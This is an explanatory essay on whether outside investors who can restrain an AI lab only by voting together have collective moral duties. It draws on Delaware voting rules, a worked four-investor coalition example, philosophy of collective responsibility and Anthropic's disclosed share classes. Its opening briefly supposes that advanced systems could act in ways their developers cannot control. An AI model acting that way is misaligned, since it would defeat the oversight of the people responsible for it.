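# Collective Duties of Investors Who Can Restrain an AI Lab Only Together

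## What does it mean to control an AI lab jointly but not individually?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence need a great deal of money, and many raise it from several outside investors. Sometimes no investor has enough votes to decide a matter alone, but two or three of them together do. If such a company trains or releases a system that it should have held back, each investor can truthfully say that it could not have prevented this alone, even though the investors could have prevented it together. What they owed to the people at risk is partly a question of company law, which fixes who can decide what, and partly a question of moral philosophy, where writers have argued for decades over whether groups can have duties or deserve blame.

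A frontier lab is a company working on the most capable AI systems of its day. Many researchers and the heads of several labs have warned that such systems could help people make weapons or attack computer networks, or could act in ways their developers cannot control. Competition gives each lab a reason to hurry. Restraining a lab could mean barring larger training runs until its current model has passed agreed safety tests, requiring outside audits, or delaying a release.

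### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries a claim on the profits the company pays out, a claim on whatever remains if the company closes, and a vote. The details vary by place, but many large American companies register in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share has one vote unless the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document, or "charter") provides otherwise.

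Charters often depart from one vote per share. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows a company to divide its shares into classes with full votes, limited votes or none. Fox Corporation, the subject of a ruling from the Delaware Courts, has Class B shares with one vote each and Class A shares with none, except on matters that the charter or the statute reserves for them. An investor's share of the capital is therefore a poor guide to its share of the votes. An investor could supply a fifth of a lab's capital and have no vote, while founders who own a small part of a company can keep most of the votes.

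Founders and employees of young companies typically hold common stock, while professional investors usually buy preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock for certain payments. Under the template *Certificate of Incorporation* from NVCA, the trade body of American venture capital firms, if the company closes or is sold, holders of preferred stock recover at least the price they paid, as far as the assets allow, before holders of common stock receive anything.

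Shareholders of either kind do not run the company. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter gives that job to the board of directors, and shareholders' main power is to choose the board. By default they choose by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes fill the seats. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* explains that a director can therefore win without a majority, but a block with more than half the votes can fill every seat it is allowed to vote on. A charter may weaken this control through cumulative voting, which multiplies each holder's ordinary number of votes by the number of seats and lets the holder put them all on one candidate. On a board of five, any holder with more than a sixth of the votes can then be sure of one seat. The seat gives that holder a voice on the board and some access to information, but the other four directors can outvote its director.

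A charter may also let one class of shares elect its own directors. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors as well as elect them. Exceptions include directors elected by a single class and boards whose members serve staggered terms.

Investors with preferred stock can often also block company actions through protective provisions, which Business Law Today defines as lists of actions that a company cannot take without the consent of a specified percentage of the preferred stock. The law firm Reed Smith's *Why Do VCs Need Protective Provisions Anyway* (2016) gives the issue of new shares as an example, and describes the usual threshold as a majority of the preferred holders and sometimes a supermajority. A lead investor may try to turn this shared power into one it can exercise alone, by asking for a sentence in the charter that requires the consent to always include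 its own. Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* warns founders that this amounts to a veto for one investor, even one with less than half of the preferred stock.

Consent rights let investors block an action on the list, but not order an audit or a test. Investors also can't add actions to the list by interpretation later, because, as Business Law Today notes, the special rights of preferred stock have to be explicit. A right to refuse new shares therefore doesn't let them refuse a training run. It may still give them leverage, meaning any way of changing a company's conduct, whether through votes, money, contracts or public pressure. For example, a lab that badly needs to issue shares might accept an audit in exchange for their consent.

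Finally, a charter can require more than a simple majority for a decision. The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter permits charters to require a larger vote for any corporate action than the law does. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, only the same larger vote can then remove that requirement. One company in a case before the Delaware Courts adopted such a rule when it first sold shares to the public, and from then on needed two thirds of its voting power to change any of five articles of its charter.

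### The four-investor lab

An invented lab, simpler than any real one, has four outside investors. A holds 28 per cent of the votes, B 26, C 20 and D 11, and the founders hold the other 15. A, B, C and D are co-investors, meaning outside investors in the same lab, whether or not they have any agreement with each other. Someone proposes a binding safety condition that would forbid any training run above a stated size until outside testers have cleared the previous model. Suppose the condition is worth having, the founders oppose it, and it needs more than 50 per cent of all votes to pass.

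Unlike an ordinary Delaware company, the four-investor lab has a charter under which a shareholder vote on a safety condition binds the company. In an ordinary Delaware company, shareholders could not add such a condition to the charter by themselves. The board must first adopt a resolution in favour of the change, and then the shareholders vote, with a separate vote for any class of shares whose rights would suffer. Delaware law seems to allow the lab's arrangement, since the board's authority is subject to contrary terms in the charter. Without such a term, a majority would have to replace the directors who opposed the condition.

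No investor can pass the condition alone. Even A, the largest, falls 22 points short of the halfway mark. Of the six pairs, only A and B get past it, though A and C come close with 48. Any three investors can pass the condition, but a trio that includes both A and B doesn't need its third member.

| Investors voting together | Votes (per cent) | Enough to impose the condition (over one half)? | Enough to block a two-thirds change (over one third)? |
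|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 28 | No | No |
| A and B | 54 | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | 48 | No | Yes |
| A and D | 39 | No | Yes |
| B and C | 46 | No | Yes |
| B and D | 37 | No | Yes |
| C and D | 31 | No | No |
| A, B and C | 74 | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| A, C and D | 59 | Yes | Yes |
| B, C and D | 57 | Yes | Yes |

A set of investors with enough votes or other power to impose a decision is a winning coalition, and it is minimal if it needs every member to do so. The lab has three minimal winning coalitions: A and B with 54 per cent of the votes, A, C and D with 59, and B, C and D with 57. C has nearly twice as many votes as D, but they have the same power to change the result on this ballot, because each can do so only if the other votes yes and exactly one of A and B does.

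The investors in this lab have joint control, meaning that several of them can settle a decision by acting together but none can settle it alone. The corresponding legal idea is narrower. Under the Delaware Code's rules on conflicts of interest, a shareholder is controlling if it has a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to wield the same power as a majority holder. Several shareholders form a "control group" only if an agreement, arrangement or understanding between them makes them controlling together. None of the four investors has even a third of the votes. A and B have joint control from the day they own their shares, but they are not a control group until they reach some understanding.

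An investor is pivotal if its choice changes the outcome, given what the others do. If only A votes yes, B is pivotal, because its 26 points would lift the total to 54, while C and D are not. If A and C both vote yes, B or D could each pass the condition by joining them. If all four vote yes, nobody is pivotal, because the condition would pass with 57 per cent even without A. If all four vote no, nobody is pivotal, because one changed vote could bring the total to at most 28. Each investor could then truthfully say that its own vote made no difference, although together they could have passed the condition with 35 points to spare.

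Blocking a decision takes fewer votes when passing it requires a supermajority. Suppose the safety condition is already in the charter, the founders want to remove it, and removal requires a two-thirds vote. Investors need just over a third of the votes to keep it. None has that many alone, but every pair except C and D is a blocking coalition, a set of investors large enough to stop a decision that others want. If only C and D resist, the founders can remove the condition with the support of A and B, which gives them 69 per cent of the votes.

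A two-thirds rule would, however, make it harder for investors to introduce the condition in the first place. With the founders opposed, A and B could no longer do it, and A, B and D would fall just short with 65% of the vote. The proposal would pass only if A, B and C all voted for it, so any one of them could block it by abstaining, and D's vote would never affect the result. How much a given set of investors can restrain the lab therefore depends on what the charter already contains as well as on who holds the shares.

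### Groups, duties and blame

The lab is a group agent, an organised group that can decide and act as one, but its co-investors are an unstructured group, a set of people or firms with no shared procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes Peter French's similar distinction between an aggregate, "merely a collection of people", and a conglomerate, an organisation with an identity beyond that of the people in it. French's criteria for a conglomerate are procedures by which the group can choose a course of action, standards of conduct that it enforces on its members, and defined roles that carry powers. The lab has all three, and the co-investors have none. An organisation can also keep its identity while members come and go, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* observes. If A sells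 its shares to a newcomer, the lab is still the same company, but there is no comparable body of investors for the newcomer to join.

The shareholders' meeting is a procedure of the lab, not of the four investors as a group, and the founders vote in it too. A, B, C and D can cast their votes there, but the meeting gives them no way to decide among themselves how to vote. Each investor is probably a fund or a corporation with its own board, but four group agents can still make up an unstructured group.

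Investors can easily cross this boundary, however. The Delaware Code allows two or more shareholders to agree in writing on how they will vote, or on a procedure for deciding. A and B could sign such an agreement within days, and would then have something much closer to a common will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry May calls an aggregate a "putative group" if it already has the leadership and solidarity it would need to organise itself. Four investors who know one another and meet at the same company events may well fit that description, but thousands of small shareholders who bought on a stock exchange probably do not.

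Suppose the four investors fail to impose the condition and the lab goes ahead with an unsafe training run. People often confuse three questions about such a case. The first is whether the investors had a collective duty to impose the condition, meaning a duty that several parties hold together and none holds alone. The second is what each investor had to do, which might include voting yes, writing to the others or sharing what it knew. The third is who is to blame for the failure.

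The answers can differ. Suppose A wrote to the other three, offered its votes and got no reply. If the four had a duty to impose the condition, they failed in it, yet A may have done everything that anyone could ask of A. Or suppose all four voted no because a competent auditor had wrongly told them that the run was safe. They failed to do something they ought to have done, on at least one common understanding of "ought", but it would be harsh to blame them. French made a related point about blame. He held that we cannot infer from a group's blameworthiness whether any particular member deserves blame, and that we have to look at what that member did.

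A's duty concerns the vote it has yet to cast. Whether A is to blame for what it has already done depends on what it knew, what pressure it was under and, on some views, how matters happened to turn out. People can therefore breach the same duty without being to blame for the same things, as in Joel Feinberg's example of drunk drivers, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Many people drive home drunk and one of them injures someone. All of them did what they ought not to have done, but only one is guilty of the injury. Similarly, the investors in two labs might neglect the same precaution, and only one of the labs might go on to cause harm.

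The distinction affects how far the older literature applies. Most philosophical writing on "collective responsibility" concerns blame for harm that has already happened, and the fiercest critics of the idea were objecting to blame. H. D. Lewis, who called it "barbarous" in 1948, thought it wrong to hold one person guilty of what another had done. An investor could agree with Lewis and still have to ask whether it ought to call the other investors before the vote, because a duty to call them would concern only its own conduct.

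## Can a group with no organisation have a moral duty?

Much of the modern debate about this question goes back to a 1970 paper by the philosopher Virginia Held, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* Held wrote about responsibility for past failures, but her argument matters for duties as well. As Anne Schwenkenbecher points out in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013), a group is at fault for doing nothing only if it ought to have done something.

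### Strangers on the subway

Held describes passengers in a subway car who watch one person beat another to death. Two or more of them could very probably subdue the attacker without serious injury to themselves, but nobody intervenes. Held thinks we would hold the passengers responsible, as a collection, for failing to act as a group, although they are strangers with no leader and no way of making decisions. In another of her cases, bystanders try to help an injured person whom none of them can save alone, but they argue about what to do until the victim bleeds to death. She considers them responsible for failing to reach a decision.

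The cases differ in how obvious the remedy is. The passengers only have to pull the attacker away, so they are at fault for not acting. The bystanders disagree about how to help, so they should first have found a way to choose. Held also thinks people are responsible only if they are aware of what they are doing or failing to do. Someone who throws a bomb through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even without knowing that anyone was home, but someone who rings a doorbell is not responsible if they didn't know it was wired to a bomb. Held thinks a random collection can have this awareness, and *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) quotes her as saying that this involves no "inexplicable group awareness" beyond the awareness of the members.

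The lab's four investors could fail in either way. If the safety condition is already on the ballot, A, B, C and D only have to vote for it. If they agree that the next training run is dangerous, but A wants outside testers and B wants a six-month delay, Held's second case suggests that they ought to decide how to choose before time runs out.

Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, agrees with Held's verdict on the bleeding victim but explains it differently. Held stresses that the bystanders lack such things as a decision procedure or a representative. Petersson thinks they are responsible partly because each of them is considering what the group could do and acts wrongly with respect to those options. He cites Stanley Bates's 1971 remark that Held's groups are less random than she suggests, because they all discuss what they might do together and have at least an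 informal way of deciding.

Petersson supports his view with a case in which you and one other person could free someone from under a girder, but only by pulling at the same moment. You fail to, and the victim dies. If the two of you could not communicate, Petersson blames nobody. If one of you refused even to think about what you could do together, he holds that person individually responsible for the consequences. If you both agreed to pull, but argued over whether to do it on "three" or on "ten" until it was too late, he thinks you may be responsible as a group. The pair could have saved the victim in every version, so being able to save someone together cannot by itself make two people responsible. Otherwise any two people who failed to lift the girder would be responsible, even if they had never heard of the accident.

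Petersson is more cautious than Held about large groups for the same reason. Held discussed whether the inhabitants of a country might be responsible for not organising to overthrow its political system. Petersson replies that some of them may be shepherds in remote areas who have no idea what organised people could achieve, and that blaming them for not organising would be absurd. The small shareholders of a listed company may be in a similar position.

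Petersson also rejects Torbjörn Tännsjö's proposal to count any set of people as an agent whose beliefs and desires are those of its members, listed together. We cannot work out the group's decision from such a list. Suppose that A and B favour the safety condition while C and D oppose it. The four investors favour it by 54 to 31 if we count votes, are tied if we count each investor equally, and reject it if the rule is unanimity. Until they adopt a rule, none of these results is the group's decision.

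Schmid criticises another of Held's claims, that if a random collection is responsible for failing to do something, then every member is responsible for it too, perhaps to very different degrees. He asks what that "something" could be. If the attacker was stronger than any one passenger, no passenger could have subdued him alone, and none was obliged to risk their life trying. Each could have tried to organise the others, but that is a task for an individual, so failing to do it doesn't explain how the group failed. Schmid then imagines a passenger who calls the police and appeals to everyone in the car, but they all avoid eye contact. The passengers failed to act together, but this one did nothing wrong. A would be in the same position if it wrote to B, C and D and got no reply.

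Schmid proposes that strangers are responsible together when they know, as a "we", what they ought to be doing. He adapts a story about the physicist Ernst Mach, who boarded a bus and thought poorly of a shabby man, not realising that he was looking into a mirror. In Schmid's version, the man in the mirror is rudely blocking an elderly passenger's way. Mach knows that somebody is behaving badly, but not that he himself is, so his knowledge is the wrong kind to make him responsible.

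Schmid argues that groups need the same kind of self-knowledge in the plural. If each of the four investors read an alarming test report in private and thought "the shareholders ought to stop this", they would still lack it. They would need to attend to the danger together and share a moral outlook before they could think "we ought to stop this". A single call about the report might be enough. An investor could not easily escape the duty by skipping the call, since Schmid holds that anyone who sees the danger and thinks the others have missed it must first draw their attention to it.

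### The agency objection

A sceptic can grant all of this and still say that the four investors, however well they understand their situation, have no way of taking a decision as a group. Philosophers call this the agency objection:

1. Only something that can deliberate and act can have a moral duty.
2. An unstructured group cannot deliberate or act.
3. So an unstructured group has no moral duties.

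In *Abilities and Obligations*, Stephanie Collins defends a version of the argument that concerns the ability to make decisions. In support of the first premise, she points out that we give orders to and make demands of adults, companies and states, but not infants or volcanoes. She thinks this is because duties exist to guide decisions, so there is no point in ascribing one to something that doesn't make decisions. People with an excuse for not fulfilling a duty usually still owe something, such as an apology or compensation. Nobody expects that of an infant, which suggests that infants have no duties, rather than duties they are excused from fulfilling.

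On the second premise, Collins considers the ways an unstructured group might seem to decide. Suppose A, B, C and D each decide to vote for the condition. Collins would count four decisions with the same content, because each investor had the final say over its own vote and no other. Even if A persuaded the others, B, C and D still made their own decisions. Or suppose each investor says "I'll vote yes if you will." The votes now depend on one another, but that doesn't make them a joint decision. A driver may likewise decide to turn left only if the car in front does, and the two drivers have not decided anything together. Collins gives the same answer when people exchange their promises openly, because a series of messages can cause people to act without itself being a decision.

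Her argument rests on a wider account of groups in her book *Group Duties* (2019), which Gendreau (2020) summarises in a review also titled *Group Duties*. Collins divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. The people walking down a street at a given moment are a combination, with no common goal or common way of making decisions. Members of a coalition share a goal and believe that others who share it will work with them, but they have no procedure for making decisions as a group. People around the world who want to cut greenhouse gas emissions are an example. A collective has such a procedure, which is separate from how its members decide for themselves and can respond to moral considerations. States are collectives, and so are friends who choose a weekend outing together.

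Collins holds that only collectives, by which she means group agents, have duties as groups. A combination has no aim for a duty to engage with. A coalition has an aim but no way of choosing the means or sharing out the work. In either case, she says, the group's supposed duty is really several duties that belong to its members.

The four investors might be any of these. If D cares only about its returns, they are a combination. If all four want the lab to be safe and expect one another to help, they are a coalition. If A and B sign a voting agreement, they become a collective with 54 per cent of the votes, and even Collins would agree that it can have a duty to impose the condition.

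The dividing line is not always clear, though. Collins allows a collective's procedure to exist entirely in a leader's head if the members are committed to it and could leave. Gendreau complains that Collins doesn't make clear how much commitment this takes. Suppose B, C and D have followed A's voting recommendations for years. They may have accepted A's judgement as their procedure, or they may simply have agreed with A each time. It seems odd that whether the group has a duty to prevent a disaster should depend on which is true.

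Collins thinks the members of looser groups still have duties as individuals. Under her "Coordination Principle", when no other group is better able to meet a moral demand, each member must respond to the others with a view to producing the outcome or forming a collective that can produce it. She would therefore expect A to contact B, even though she thinks A and B have no collective duty yet.

She has also narrowed her claim. In *Abilities and Obligations* she admits that her earlier defence had two large gaps, one being that it covered only some of the ways a group might seem to decide. Her newer argument concerns very large groups, such as humanity or everyone who emits carbon, and she concedes that joint obligations "may be more plausible" for two people, because a demand to halt climate change is too remote from anything a single person can decide. A demand that four investors impose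 a safety condition, by contrast, gives each of them something fairly definite to think about. In this respect co-investors are much closer to a pair of people than to humanity, so the strongest form of her case against collective duties does not cover them.

### Duties that several parties hold together

Schwenkenbecher agrees with Collins that only agents can have duties and that an unstructured group is not an agent. But she argues that several agents can hold one duty together without the group itself holding it. She compares this to two people performing a dance that neither could perform alone. They do so without the couple being a third dancer.

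Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, develops the idea from a real accident in 2011, in which a motorcyclist lay trapped under a burning car. Passers-by tried to lift the car but were too few, until eight people managed it together. None of them had a duty to lift it alone, since none of them could. Schwenkenbecher objects to the individualist view that each had only a duty to contribute, because it implies that nobody had a duty to save the motorcyclist. On that view, if everyone had walked past, we could accuse them of not pushing, but not of failing in a duty to save his life.

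She also argues that the joint duty explains the individual ones. One person pushing at a car achieves nothing, so a passer-by has reason to push only as part of a joint lift. The individualist might reply that a duty to help people sometimes requires working with others, and that a theory with one kind of duty is simpler than one with two. Schwenkenbecher borrows her answer from Bill Wringe, who also defends collective duties. He doubts that they are a new kind of duty, rather than a familiar kind with a new kind of bearer. He also thinks that one underlying duty gives a more unified picture than many unconnected duties to cooperate.

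This argument is stronger for the four-investor lab than for the accident, because more than one coalition could pass the condition. A duty on A and B alone would excuse C and D for no good reason, and a duty on everyone to vote yes would demand more votes than the condition needs. A single duty to get the condition passed, held by all four together, avoids both problems. Collins could get a similar result by making each investor's duty depend on what the others are doing. This would work, but it is hard to explain why each duty depends on the others' actions in that way without mentioning the result the four are meant to achieve together.

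Schwenkenbecher thinks joint duties are rare. They require joint ability, meaning that each person can do their part and the group can communicate and coordinate well enough to combine the parts. It must also be fairly obvious what needs doing, the aim and the set of people must be definite, and nobody whose help is needed should have to make a disproportionate sacrifice. She weighs each person's sacrifice separately. Outside emergencies, she expects such duties to be much less stringent.

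The investors do well on some of these tests. They know who the others are, they can reach one another within a day, and voting is easy. They would keep their joint ability if A left, since B, C and D can pass the condition without A, but they would lose it if A and B both sold their shares to the founders. If delaying the lab would ruin D, D need not take part, and the other three could pass the condition without D.

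The investors' case is weaker on clarity. Anyone can see that a car has to come off a trapped man, but competent investors can disagree about whether a model is dangerous and whether the proposed tests would show it. The harm might also be months away and far from certain. But Schwenkenbecher follows the philosopher Robert Goodin in thinking that larger benefits justify larger sacrifices, and an unsafe AI system might injure far more people than a road accident. Her theory would probably give the investors a joint duty once they had good evidence of danger and a definite proposal, but not if they had only a general worry about the lab.

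Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, questions the idea of joint ability that Schwenkenbecher and other defenders rely on. An agent with an ability can choose whether to use it. Several agents have no single will to choose with, so Albertzart thinks that, taken together, they "can" do something only in the sense in which smoking can cause cancer. She keeps joint abilities but treats them as relations between agents, so the power of A and B to pass the condition is a relation in which A stands to B, not a property of the pair. Defenders could accept this and still say that A and B can pass the condition, but they would have to rework the principle that joint duties presuppose joint abilities, since they have so far read it as a principle about what several agents can do as a plurality.

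In 2013 Schwenkenbecher denied that all of humanity could hold a joint duty, because people across the world cannot act jointly, but her later *Getting Our Act Together* gives a qualified defence of large-scale collective obligations. She now begins with a single person thinking about what to do. On this account, people may acquire a collective obligation if they have reason to believe that their efforts would do most good as part of a joint effort, and if they can find individual contributions that fit together.

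This starting point suggests an answer to Collins's demand that duties guide decisions. Suppose the ballot contains a strong safety condition and a weak one, and each shareholder may support only one. C and D are abstaining, and A and B cannot talk beforehand. If A and B each ask only what they should do given the other's vote, the answer is to match it, which leaves both undecided. If each asks "What should we do?", both can see that they should vote for the strong condition. A duty that A and B hold together has then guided a decision that A made alone.

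### A duty that falls on the group itself

Wringe's reply to the agency objection is more radical, because he rejects the first premise. As Schwenkenbecher reconstructs his argument, the party that has a duty need not be the party that must act on it. Children at the theatre ought to be quiet, for example, but their parents have to make sure they are. Wringe thinks a group that is not an agent can likewise have a duty if its members are agents who can act on its behalf. He wanted to show that the world's whole population could have a duty to secure everyone's means of subsistence, even though no organisation exists that could do it.

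In the four-investor lab, the duty to impose the condition would fall on the co-investors as a group, and A, B, C and D would each have to see that the group fulfilled it. An attraction of this view is that the duty doesn't depend on who the members are. If C sold its shares to a newcomer, the co-investors would still have the same duty, and the newcomer would take over C's part in it. Wringe argues that collective duties are more basic than individual ones because they can stay the same while the people who must contribute change.

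Schwenkenbecher finds the theatre example unconvincing. She argues that parents can have a duty to teach their children to respect other people, but not a duty to guarantee that the children stay silent, since nobody can have a duty that someone else do something. She also thinks Wringe conflates the duty to solve the problem with the members' duties to contribute to solving it.

Her criticism applies well to the lab case. A has no control over B's vote, so it cannot have a duty to ensure that the condition passes. Wringe could instead require only that A do what it can. That is much more reasonable, but then A has an ordinary contributory duty, a duty to do its own part, and the group's duty serves only to explain why A has it. That explanation may be useful for a scattered population that cannot yet act together, but it is less necessary for four investors who can hold a duty jointly.

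### One obvious plan, or several

Felix Pinkert also defends joint obligations. He holds that a presumed joint obligation can apply to people if and only if they are jointly able to do what it requires, so his account depends mostly on his definition of joint ability, which Collins quotes. Agents are "immediately" jointly able to do something if exactly one pattern of actions stands out as the way to do it and each of them believes that her part in that pattern is needed for the group to succeed.

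The four investors fail this test, even though any of several coalitions would be enough to restrain the lab. There may be nothing that makes one of the three minimal winning coalitions stand out. A unanimous yes vote might stand out, but then no investor is pivotal, so none has reason to believe that the group needs its vote.

Under a two-thirds rule, by contrast, the condition passes only if A, B and C all vote for it, so the stricter charter makes it clearer who has to act. If the three of them know that all their votes are needed, they satisfy Pinkert's definition.

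Collins objects that a group can be able to do something even when there are many ways to do it. The lab example supports her objection, because the investors can restrain the lab more easily under majority rule, which gives them more ways to do it, than under the two-thirds rule. Pinkert's condition still identifies a practical problem, because an investor who sees several possible coalitions may wait for one that doesn't include it. Pinkert also allows for less direct forms of joint ability, which build on the immediate kind. Presumably the investors could hold a call and agree that A and B will vote for the condition while C and D stand ready in case A or B drops out. Before the call they might have a joint obligation to confer, and only afterwards a joint obligation to vote the condition through.

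### Obligations without a group decision

Gunnar Björnsson's *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014) bases shared obligations on motivation rather than decision-making. According to Collins, he argues that individuals can share an obligation because a group can have "motivational sensitivities", which roughly means that moral considerations can move it to act. These sensitivities need not belong to anything beyond the individuals. The members of a group may therefore share an obligation if they respond to moral reasons, even without a procedure for making decisions.

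For the four-investor lab, this suggests asking whether the condition would pass if every investor took the danger as seriously as anyone could fairly expect. If so, the four investors plausibly share an obligation to pass it.

However, concern doesn't always produce coordination. A might abstain, believing that B, C and D will carry the condition, while C abstains, believing that A and B will. Only B and D would then vote for it, with 37 per cent between them, even though all four cared about the result. Björnsson's view therefore seems to work in the lab's case only if proper concern includes finding out what the others intend. Collins doubts more generally that we would make moral demands of something that could feel moved to do its duty but could not decide to do it. She recognises, however, that this objection is aimed at groups with motives of their own, and that Björnsson's proposal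 stays closer to individuals.

### The conditions for a collective duty

The defenders disagree about what a collective duty is, but there is a good deal of common ground about when the members of an unstructured group have one:

- The outcome is morally important, and no member can achieve it, or achieve it nearly as well, alone.
- The members can achieve it together. Each can do its part, the parts fit together, and success would not be a fluke.
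- They can communicate or coordinate in some other way before it is too late.
- They know, or can readily find out, what is at stake, what would help and who else is involved.
- The cost to each member whose help is needed is in proportion to the good they would do, and no weightier duty stands in the way.
- No organised body is better placed to act.

Not all defenders would accept every condition on the list. Wringe wants to assign collective duties to humanity, which can hardly communicate or coordinate as the list requires, and Pinkert adds that a single plan should stand out. The last condition on the list needs care when applied to an AI lab. The lab is an organised body and is better placed than anyone to restrain itself, but its investors cannot rely on that once the founders have refused. They would have a better reason not to step in if a regulator had the power and the time to stop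 the training run.

Collins and her opponents largely agree on what A should do before a vote: contact the other investors, find out what they intend and help to assemble enough votes. They differ more on when A has done enough. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle*, holds that people with a joint obligation may be responsible for the success of the joint action, including coordinating it and making sure that members know what they need to know. On this view, an investor that votes yes and then ignores the matter has not done enough. Collins can often criticise the same investor for failing to respond to the others, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

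The question matters most when every investor can show that it behaved reasonably. Suppose A and C vote for the condition, while B and D abstain because they received a false message that it already had enough support. The condition fails with 48 per cent. If each investor responded sensibly to what it knew, Collins would have to say that nobody breached a duty, although each may now have a new duty to try again. Schwenkenbecher could say that the four still owe the people at risk the result they jointly failed to deliver, regardless of who, if anyone, was to blame for the failed vote. Those people could then address their demand to all four investors at once, without first working out which of them should have checked the message.

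## Do the outside investors in today's leading labs have joint control, and could they use it?

The four investors in the invented lab can impose a safety condition by voting together, and most of the arguments about their duties depend on that power. Investors in real labs may not have it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the easiest lab to check because it had to disclose who would control it before it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026.

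### Anthropic after its listing

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a description of its business and ownership with the securities regulator. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders.
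- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board, and generally has no other vote.
- Class N shares mostly belong to business partners. They give the same claim on profits as Class A but no votes, except where the law requires them.
- Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders and carry votes on a few matters only.

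Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' share of the votes, so all Class A holders together always have 49.9 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect a result "regardless of how they vote".

Outside investors have even fewer votes than this suggests, because the founders own Class A shares too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's share of the total vote from this stock at 1.6 per cent, or 11.2 per cent for all seven. That leaves at most 38.7 per cent for everyone else, including employees. Winning a general vote would also achieve little, since it fills only a minority of the board's seats. Even the trust has to work through the directors it elects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out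 that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

Outside investors could have joint control if the founders were deadlocked. Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, and a majority decides. Lichtenberg reports that without a majority, the share follows the split among Class A holders, so the side with more Class A votes wins. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that this rule requires a quorum (a minimum turnout). Suppose three founders support a safety proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. The two camps own about the same number of Class A shares, so a bare majority of the outside votes would decide the outcome. The investors would lose that power if one founder changed sides.

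The founders' share can also lapse if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days, although Libnanews reports a further wait of 450 days before Anthropic takes the share back. Class A holders would then decide general matters, and outside investors could well have joint control over those decisions. Investors still could not choose most of the board, because the trust would keep its share. The directors would also begin to serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so investors could not replace all the directors the trust does not choose at once.

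The seven founders control Anthropic only jointly. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of them can direct the 50.1 per cent, so a founder's vote is decisive only when the other six split evenly. But unlike the outside investors, the founders have the shared decision procedure that Collins requires. She could therefore accept that Founder LLC has a duty to restrain Anthropic and deny that the investors have one.

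Anthropic's largest outside investors have no vote on general matters, although anyone who buys a share on the stock exchange does. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.7 per cent of the company and Google's at 13.7 per cent, all of it in Class N shares. Amazon cannot gain votes by converting its shares, because they generally become Class A only when it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

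Amazon and Google do have joint control over one narrow matter, the separate class vote on charter changes that would harm Class N. Amazon owns 33.9 per cent of the class and Google 31.6 per cent, so neither has a majority alone, but together they have 65.5 per cent. They could jointly block such a change, which protects their investment but wouldn't help them stop a training run.

### What shareholders could do before

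Anthropic's shareholders had more power over its trust before the listing. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that a supermajority of the company's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried thinks this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees who expected investors to use it would back down first.

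The charter from that period shows how hard the switch was to use. A blogger who follows AI companies obtained a copy from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. From November 2025, a year after the trust's powers had fully phased in, shareholders could change the trust's place in the charter in either of two ways:

- **By class:** at least 75 per cent of the founders' voting common stock, at least 50 per cent of the Series A preferred stock (from an early funding round), and at least 75 per cent of the other voting preferred stock.
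- **Overall:** at least 85 per cent of all votes, leaving out the trust's own and any non-voting shares.

Before that date, approval required either a simple majority of each of the same three classes or 75 per cent of all votes. In both cases, three quarters of the board also had to agree. Once the trust had elected three of the five directors, board approval required the agreement of at least two of those three.

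Fried's description therefore probably overstates outside investors' power. They could not use the class route without the founders, and they could use the overall route only if the founders and their allies held no more than 15 per cent of the votes. Financial Express reports that each of the seven founders held about 3.6 per cent of Class A just before the offering, or about a quarter in total. If the founders' share of the votes was similar under the old charter, they could have blocked the overall route too. However, AI Lab Watch warns that the trust's founding agreement was not public and might have given shareholders other powers.

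Using the kill switch would also remove a restraint on Anthropic, whereas the safety condition in the four-investor lab would add one. Investors who wanted to protect the trust could more usefully refuse to help abolish it. To be sure of protecting it, they had to block both ways of abolishing it, for example by withholding more than a quarter of the voting preferred stock outside Series A and more than 15 per cent of all votes. Investors could combine their holdings to reach these thresholds, so several of them may well have been able to block abolition together.

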